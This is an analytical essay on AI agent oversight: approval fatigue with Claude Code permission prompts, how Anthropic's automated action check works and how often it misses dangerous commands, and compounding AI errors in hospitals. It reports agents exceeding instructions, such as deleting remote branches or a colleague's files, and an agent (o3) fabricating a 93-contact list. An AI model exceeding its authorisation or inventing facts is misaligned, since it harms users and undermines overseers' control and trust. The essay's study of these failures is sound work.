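Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. That interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it casts more doubt on the comparison with the automated check than on the finding that people approved dangerous commands. The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

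People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

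Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants finished the whole task in two to three minutes. They should have refused more than a third of the requests, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The low-prevalence effect could therefore explain part of the gap between 60% and 13.6%.

Yan's results also complicate the idea that fewer prompts would restore attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Those participants answered ten prompts instead of eighteen but blocked those seven actions only 54% of the time. Even eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, whereas the example in *Oversight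 Has a Capacity* is a reviewer on the three-hundredth approval.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing rules had already made them feel protected. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group and its members saw only the prompts their own rules produced.

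### Where users still pay attention

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like a high override rate for alerts, that figure cannot show whether users read the prompts. The company also reports a more informative figure, which is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

Users reject plans more often than commands, which suggests that they save their attention for the decisions where it matters more. If they had stopped paying attention to everything, they would presumably approve plans almost as readily as commands. Another possible explanation is that plans give users more to object to, since a safe plan can still solve the problem in an ugly way. Either way, a user has to read at least some of a plan to object to its approach, so the rejections are decent evidence that people read many plans. The 3% of prompts that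 users reject are much weaker evidence that they read commands.

Reading an agent's plan closely, rather than every command, is a sensible way to save effort because one plan can cover fifty commands. But it protects the user only if the commands match the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote repository. The user would probably have seen nothing wrong with a plan to "clean up old branches".

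Developers also report checking some requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. Yet 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

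These answers are hard to reconcile with testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Low stakes in the test environment may explain part of the difference. People also have to notice that a request is a deletion before they can give it extra attention. After fifty harmless prompts, they may click before they notice, and they might not know that they did. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people working with a coding agent, participants readily caught visible failures but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. Interviews and surveys will therefore tend to miss the most important lapses.

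Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal the damage.

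Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they face. Perhaps people who approve carelessly run into more incidents. Either way, warning campaigns seem unlikely to help much.

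### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Many experienced users don't answer the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

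More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it counts against the view that experienced users have given up on oversight. But the interruptions are not necessarily safety checks. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. And people who reached 750 sessions probably differed from those who stopped after ten.

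An interruption also comes later than a refusal. A programmer who sees the agent going wrong can stop it and undo its edits, but can't always recover a deleted database. Watching works best where mistakes are visible and reversible. Software suits it unusually well because programmers can test their work before release, and Anthropic warns that the same shift may be slower or different in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Medical and legal work may be among those fields.

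### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Approval fatigue could in principle disappear after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also causes a longer-lasting problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person needs expertise in the task, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and the habit of questioning it. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves. As the agent takes over more of the work, they get less practice and follow the agent less closely, so they are least prepared when they have to step in to handle a rare failure.

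The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop specific to AI, which arises because developers often use human approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, developers may end up training agents to produce more of them, which would make later oversight harder.

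*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence for lasting damage comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, including an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The experiment with 1,053 testers cannot establish whether such damage occurs, because it measured decline within one session rather than skills lost over a year. Anthropic's figures on interruptions are weak evidence against lasting damage, since people whose skills had badly decayed would presumably notice fewer reasons to intervene. The training loop seems possible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and have not shown it in a deployed agent.

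They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas the user has to authorise an agent's actions while the work is under way. They conclude that developers and employers should redesign the work around human attention rather than remove the person.

### Letting software approve routine actions

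Anthropic concludes instead that if people approve nearly everything, a second AI model may as well approve the routine actions, leaving people to intervene when needed. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

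Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, first published in March 2026, describes an automated check on the agent's actions. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no approval. For most other actions, a model checks the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands to determine whether the user authorised the action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to consult the user.

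In Anthropic's tests for that post, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so an attentive person had caught some of the dangers in the set. Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

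The right comparison therefore depends on what people would otherwise do. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The check adds protection for those users, who had little or none, but it could reduce protection for the minority who read everything.

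Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, and careful or experienced users may have chosen differently from others. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they are not rates of harm in everyday use.

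### Who checks the checker

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions the agents' automated checks allowed. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. The checks in Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex approved 80% and 93% of such actions, respectively.

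Most of these failures occurred because the request left out a rule. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this rule. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checks missed only 8% to 26%. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help.

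A person may know such rules without having written them down, which is an advantage over an automated check. But this knowledge prevents harm only if the person reads the prompt and can tell from it whose files would be affected. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would have done better.

Having a person supervise the check is difficult because the dangerous commands it misses are hard to find. Out of 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, a check with the 89% catch rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's two tests would block about nine dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, and allow one dangerous command. Someone could review the 49 blocked commands in about an hour. But to find the dangerous one that got through, they would have to do the tedious work the check was meant to replace and search the 9,951 commands it allowed.

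Keeping the old prompts as a backup would have added little in Anthropic's experiment. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than the testers, though Yan's results give little reason to assume so.

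Organisations could review their agents' actions afterwards, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited them. Automatic approval may also shift the burden from approving actions to reviewing code. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users submit about 25% more packages of code changes. Those changes also need review, and 69% of the developers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents already produce.

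## How low-stakes errors add up across features

Careless checking does limited damage if the errors it lets through stay small and separate. Step 4 of the argument holds that they don't, because errors add up across features, or interact and make each other worse. This can happen in four ways:

- **Addition:** many rare errors make a large total.
- **Chaining:** one feature's output becomes another's input, so a single mistake turns up in several places.
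- **Feedback:** acting on one model's predictions changes the data that another model depends on.
- **Common cause:** features that share a model, a vendor or a source of data go wrong together.

Addition, chaining, feedback and common cause can all produce a systemic risk that reviews of single features miss. Addition is the easiest to uncover, since someone only has to add up the errors. With the other three, every feature can pass its own review, and the problem lies in the connections between features.

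### Simple addition

Suppose a hospital runs 40 embedded features that each produce 500 outputs a day, and 0.5% of the outputs contain a consequential error. That makes 100 such errors among 20,000 outputs a day. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 20 get through. If overstretched reviewers catch only 50%, 50 get through, which adds about 11,000 missed errors a year. For each feature, missed errors rise on average from 0.5 to 1.25 a day.

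The figures are invented, but an error rate of 0.5% is not unrealistically high. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, cites studies that found fabrication rates of around 1% to 3%, which it describes as relatively low. These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a fabrication. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a rollout in which scribes assisted more than 300,000 patient encounters in ten weeks. If 1% of those notes contained a fabrication, clinicians would have had more than 3,000 faulty notes to find.

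Many of these errors would be harmless or easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic where the scribe once turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care. Another time, after a patient had described their history of cancer, it drafted advice to continue chemotherapy. A hurried cardiologist could more easily have missed that error, because it reads like something a doctor might write.

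### Why separate audits miss the change

Suppose the hospital audits 100 outputs from each feature after review. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, 0.1% of reviewed outputs still contain one, so the hospital should find an average of 0.1 errors per audit. If reviewers catch only 50%, it should find 0.25. The table compares these audits with one that pools the results for all 40 features.

| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 50% |
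|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through each day | 20 | 50 |
| Expected errors in one feature's audit (100 outputs) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Chance that this audit finds nothing | 90% | 78% |
| Expected errors in the pooled audit (4,000 outputs) | 4 | 10 |
| Chance that the pooled audit finds nine or more | 2% | 67% |

The person responsible for one feature would probably find no errors on either occasion and conclude that the feature was working well. The pooled audit would probably reveal the change. It requires no extra reading, only someone to combine the results, because the 40 separate audits already cover the same 4,000 outputs. To get equally good evidence from a single feature, its owner would have to audit everything it produced for eight days.

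Pooling works in this example because reviewers became less careful with every feature at once, as they would if spillover were strong. If they became less careful with only one feature, the expected total would rise from 4 to 4.15, and nobody would notice. The audit also depends on auditors recognising errors that the original reviewers missed.

Small harms, even when their total is large, become a systemic risk through accumulation only if nobody adds them up. If the errors are independent, the daily total will stay fairly close to its average, and a hospital that knows the total can decide whether to tolerate it, as it does with other routine mistakes.

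### One feature's output as another's input

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's chart wrongly lists diabetes. The billing feature then suggests a diabetes code, the risk score counts diabetes as a risk factor, and a drafted letter to a specialist mentions it. A physician who checks the letter against the summary will find that the two agree. The three downstream features all handled their input correctly, so testing any one of them would find no fault. When another physician opens the chart a year later, the diagnosis will seem to have three or four sources.

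In research on driverless cars, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) distinguishes a primary error, which arises within a component, from a propagated error, which occurs when an earlier stage supplies wrong input. According to the paper, a reliability model that ignores propagation can underestimate the risk that the whole system fails.

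Errors spread through medical records before AI. Clinicians have long copied mistakes from old notes into new ones, and a digoxin order for ten times the correct dose followed a patient from one institution to another and contributed to the patient's death. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that AI scribes give errors another way into the record. If a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it, and other AI tools may summarise or code the incomplete note. Sorin and Klang call for research that tracks errors after the physician signs the note, which suggests that little has been done. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the same concern about risk models and quality dashboards that draw on the notes.

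In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors pass through one step of such a chain, from an interpreter's speech to an AI scribe's notes. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted appointments as patient, clinician and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the mistakes (55%), and the other's contained 12 (60%).

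Most of these mistakes concerned the patient's words. The scribes reproduced 80% and 100% of the errors in what the patient had said, but only 30% and 20% of the errors in what the clinician had said. One scribe made an omission worse. The patient said they did not hear well and had ringing in one ear, the interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and the note recorded "no other hearing problems". But the scribes also repaired some mistakes. One included a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out, apparently because the scribe had picked up the original Spanish.

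Twenty scripted mistakes are too few for a precise rate, and the scribes dated from August 2025, but a rough rate is enough to show how errors spread between features. If each wrong output feeds *m* later outputs, and each of those repeats the error with probability *r*, one error leads to an average of *m* × *r* errors at the next stage. With *r* at 55%, a wrong summary that feeds a code, a score and a letter would produce an average of 1.65 further errors. If each of those fed only one more output, the next stage would have about 0.9 errors and the one after that 0.5. On these assumptions, errors multiply when many features read the same document and fade when each output feeds only one other, so mistakes in summaries and visit notes would do the most damage.

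The true rate between two AI features could be much higher than 55%. The scribes could correct mistakes because the recording contained the original words, but a billing feature that reads only the summary has nothing to check it against. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barrak of three AI agents that worked in sequence as planner, executor and critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

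### When acting on one model spoils another's data

Feedback between models can do harm even when every model works and every clinician responds well. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to develop kidney failure, and the patient recovers because clinicians treat them early. The hospital's records now show alarming test results followed by recovery. If the hospital later uses those records to train a model that predicts death, the new model will underestimate how dangerous such results are without treatment.

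Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They fixed sensitivity at 90% for the main comparisons, so a worse model had lower specificity and therefore more false alarms.

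| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once on the new records | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a model for acute kidney injury, then built one that predicts death | The death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

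When the hospital used both models at once, the damage occurred even without retraining. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that acting on one model's predictions makes the other's out of date. If clinicians treat a patient because of the kidney warning, the patient's risk of death also changes, and the risk score on the screen is no longer accurate.

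A model raises more false alarms when its specificity falls. Suppose 10% of patients will die without further treatment, and a model flags 90% of them with a specificity of 80%. Among 100 patients, it raises nine true alarms and 18 false ones. If specificity falls to 60%, the false alarms double to 36. Clinicians would then have more reason to dismiss the model's alerts, and possibly other alerts too.

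Retraining is the usual remedy when a model's accuracy drifts, but Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that preserved performance in every case. Reviewing each model separately doesn't help much either, since the team responsible for the death model would have to know which patients had been treated because of the kidney model. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to record this.

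The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain. The simulation covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data, and it had to assume how clinicians would respond. Feedback occurs only if clinicians act on the predictions. If they dismiss most alerts, as the override studies suggest they do with medication warnings, the records will change less and the models will interfere less with each other. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, said in Mount Sinai's account that the findings show predictive models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable.

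### Features that fail together

When features fail independently, errors rarely spike in many of them on the same day, but a common cause can make that happen. Suppose the 40 features let through about 20 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the hospital will almost never see more than 40 in a day. Now suppose that most of the features run on one vendor's model, and that the 40 together let through 10 errors on 99 days out of 100 and 1,010 on the day after a faulty update. The average is still 20, but the hospital has to deal with about a thousand errors at once, perhaps before anyone knows there is a problem.

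Like an update, a change in the patients can affect every model that depends on the same kind of data. During the first wave of COVID-19, sepsis alerts began to behave differently at several hospitals, and one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for heavy reliance on one algorithm, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, without an unusual event comparable to a crop disease, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

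In the model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows an invented case with three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary, using a standard model of imperfect rankings.

| Chance that | Both use their own evaluators | Both use the algorithm |
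|---|---|---|
| The first firm hires the excellent candidate | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| The first firm doesn't, but the second does | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Either firm hires the excellent candidate | 88.4% | 87.7% |

The algorithm makes better first choices. But when it is wrong, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting a fresh opinion from a separate evaluator. Neither firm gains by refusing to use it. A firm that kept its own evaluator while its rival used the algorithm would hire the excellent candidate 43.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% if it switched. Both firms therefore switch, and each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate falls from 44.2% to 43.9%.

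The loss in this case is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would eliminate it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how bad the outcome can get in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hospital features also don't compete for patients as firms compete for candidates, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But a second opinion that is not a copy of the first is still valuable in hospitals.

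### Failures that fall on the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether systems that share components fail the same people. They say that a person experiences a systemic failure when every system the person deals with fails them. To separate this from ordinary inaccuracy, they divide the observed rate of such failures by the rate that chance would produce:

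*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

If three features each fail 10% of patients independently, 0.1% of patients will experience all three failures. If 2% experience all three instead, *H* is 20 (2% divided by 0.1%), though each feature is still 90% accurate.

Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on records of different people from the same population. Sharing records generally led to more systemic failures, with some exceptions, but average error rates were nearly identical, so someone comparing only accuracy would have missed the difference.

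The researchers expected the same result when several tools used one large underlying model, which is closer to how vendors build generative features. The results were mixed. In the image tests, models with no shared foundation failed together more than models that shared one. In the language tests, the outcome depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model to each task. A shared model therefore doesn't guarantee shared failures, at least with the much smaller models of 2022.

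### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Buying features from several vendors gives little protection if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

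In *ClinEdge* (2026), Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most involving X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the second fracture. If the systems had failed independently at their individual rates, there should have been only about six cases that all seven failed, which gives an *H* of 1.8.

Doctors chose these cases because they expected AI systems to get them wrong, so the failure rates are weak evidence about routine care. The systems mostly chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions, but that result is weaker than it sounds because several of the wrong options were answers that AI systems had already given to open questions.

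Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often all of them fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about eight. The count is small, and some of the 17 might reflect mistakes in the answer key or grading, since the best of these models can solve much harder problems.

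A more basic objection is that models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. The objection is more credible partly because Raghavan helped to develop the theory of monoculture.

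But adjusting for difficulty can also hide monoculture. Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type to predict people's incomes and analysed them as a group. The models seemed to err independently, because the method attributed every shared mistake to a hard question. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other types of model. If all current language models have the same blind spot, an analysis of those models alone will attribute the resulting errors to hard questions.

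The hospital's remedy depends on why seven systems missed the patient's second fracture. A different vendor's model might help if the systems were trained on similar data, but an experienced radiologist might be the only remedy if the fracture was hard to see. Shared failures can also affect some groups of patients more than others. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. Any feature that uses the scribes' notes could inherit that difference.

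### Features that catch one another's errors

More features could also make an institution safer. If a scribe writes down the wrong dose, a drug alert may catch it. A summary that lists diabetes may look suspicious next to years of normal blood tests. The calculation with 40 features leaves out such corrections.

How much one model catches depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both accept it with probability

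*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%, so the second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family under one method of measurement, both accept 4.2%. The second model still catches more than half of the first one's mistakes, which is useful but far less than 90%.

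Choosing a checking model from a different family helped less than expected. It reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another measure, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checking model's accuracy mattered as well as its independence, so a weak model from another company was not necessarily a better check than a strong one from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed claims, and suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

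Adding more copies of the same model does little to reduce error. A group of *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Corrective oversight can repair errors but also introduce new risks, according to *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which followed 236 initial errors by seven clinical AI systems.

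A drug alert that runs on fixed rules is unlikely to share a language model's blind spots, so it may catch mistakes in AI-written text that a second language model would miss. But in most hospitals, physicians dismiss most alerts.

### Compared with work done without AI

The total number of errors alone cannot show whether AI features have made patients less safe, because hospital staff also make mistakes without them. Suppose staff did the same 20,000 tasks a day by hand and left a consequential error in 0.5% of them, or 100 a day. Even if careless reviewers let through 50 of the AI features' errors a day, the features would have halved the number of errors.

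The comparison can also favour people. Sorin and Klang describe a study by Reddy and colleagues of 11 AI scribes on five standardised visits, in which notes written by people scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Some features have no human equivalent. Without an AI summary of eleven years of notes, most physicians would read part of the chart or none of it rather than write a half-page summary themselves, and it is hard to say how many errors that causes.

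Even if the features reduce the total number of errors, their errors probably cluster more than people's do. One tired physician may get ten notes wrong in an evening, but a faulty update can affect every physician's notes at once. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since colleagues share training, habits and prejudices. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers often rejected the same applicants long before algorithms did.

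The loss of checking does harm even if the AI features still do better than manual work. A hospital that approved its features expecting 20 errors a day to get through has 30 more than that, and it could have had the benefits of AI without those extra errors.

### Documented incidents

Very few documented incidents show errors accumulating across AI features. The clearest case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

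The incident shows that chaining can happen outside a simulation, and that using models from different companies does not always prevent it. But it only wasted time, and it happened in an experiment with models that are now old. A real hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, but the problem there was a change in the patients that affected one kind of alert. There seems to be no published case of patients or members of the public being harmed because small errors built up across several embedded features.

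Incident databases may contain such cases under other descriptions. If a patient gets the wrong treatment after a specialist reads a letter that mentions diabetes, an investigator will probably examine the letter and may never look for the summary behind it. When errors only add up, there may be nothing to investigate, because each of the 50 errors a day would look like an isolated slip by a different person using a different feature. The lack of documented incidents is therefore weak evidence that accumulation is rare, but it is also a reason not to assume that accumulation is already doing serious harm.

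## Who is responsible for watching the total

A hospital that pools its audits can see errors rising across forty features even when no single audit shows the change. Step 5 of the argument is that nobody does this pooling. Hospital committees review AI and governments have written rules for it, but both mostly deal with one feature at a time.

### How a hospital reviews one feature

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, set out how a hospital should review a clinical AI tool. In outline, there are five stages:

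1. Intake: the team that wants the tool describes its purpose, its users, the test results and the known risks.
2. Risk tier: reviewers estimate how likely the tool is to harm a patient and how serious the harm would be.
3. Approval: a separate governance team examines the plan and reports to the hospital's AI committee.
4. Monitoring: named people track errors against thresholds they set in advance, and can pause the tool.
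5. Incident reports: staff report harm and near misses, and someone who understands AI helps to investigate.

A feature that drafts replies to patients would probably pass easily. Because a physician reads each draft before it goes out, reviewers would put the feature in a low tier. Joyce and colleagues think a simple feedback button and an occasional review may be enough monitoring for tools in that tier.

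The physician's attention is the main safeguard in that approval, and in the approvals of the chart summary, the billing code and most of the other features. Joyce and colleagues list human review among the standard ways to reduce a tool's risk, though they warn that automation bias makes it fallible and ask that safeguards not create undue burden. But if forty features each need 90 seconds of a physician's checking a day, forty sets of reviewers can each reasonably call the burden trivial while the physician loses an hour each day.

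Reviewing each tool thoroughly does not solve this. At Bryan Health, one of the white paper's examples, five groups cover clinical care, technology and security, law, quality, and data. Each group has a 12-question assessment, and a central workgroup combines the findings into one risk profile for the tool. The white paper describes no similar profile for the physician who will use that tool alongside all the others.

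Committees can reject AI tools. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, dropped its AI scribe vendor because the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A 25-member committee from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other areas made the decision. CommonSpirit was renegotiating the vendor's contract at the time, which gave the committee an obvious occasion to refuse.

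### Features that arrive with an update

A vendor update often doesn't prompt a new review. Suppose a committee approves a chart summary feature in January, and an update in June adds a list of suspected diagnoses. The hospital has bought nothing new, so nobody fills in an intake form. The hospital's records still list the feature as "chart summary" in the same low-risk tier, although it now does something much riskier.

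Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals watch vendor updates, review a tool again when it changes, and require vendors to point out changes that could affect safety. This works if somebody notices the update and recognises that it matters. With automatic updates like athenahealth's, the feature may already be running by then.

Idem Labs points out that when a hospital's AI committee has to activate a bundled feature, as with Epic's generative tools, the committee in effect becomes the buyer. The firm proposes a formal "activation gate" that would require the vendor to disclose how the feature works and the committee to approve it before anyone could switch it on. Idem Labs would profit from more review, but the proposal makes sense even if the firm's estimate of how many features arrive by default is wrong.

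### A survey of 51 organisations

Two widely repeated figures suggest that most hospitals could not run such a gate. Davis (2026) writes in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* that 84% of US health systems have an AI committee but only 10% keep an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use.

The figures come from a survey of 51 healthcare organisations, a much smaller base than "US health systems" implies. The CHIME Foundation, which is affiliated with an association of hospital technology executives, ran the survey. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, announced the results in *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (December 2025). The 10% is five organisations. Even if the 51 were a random sample, which nothing suggests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

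The 10% figure counts only the five organisations that used automated monitoring to detect AI capabilities in their products. A hospital that kept a complete list by hand would be in the other 90%, so the survey does not show that nine in ten hospitals have no list.

In the survey, 51% of organisations relied on vendors' release notes to find out about AI in their products, and the same share relied on informal discovery. Only 59% had a formal, documented process requiring approval before they put AI into use. In the other 41%, a feature could presumably go live without anyone breaking a rule.

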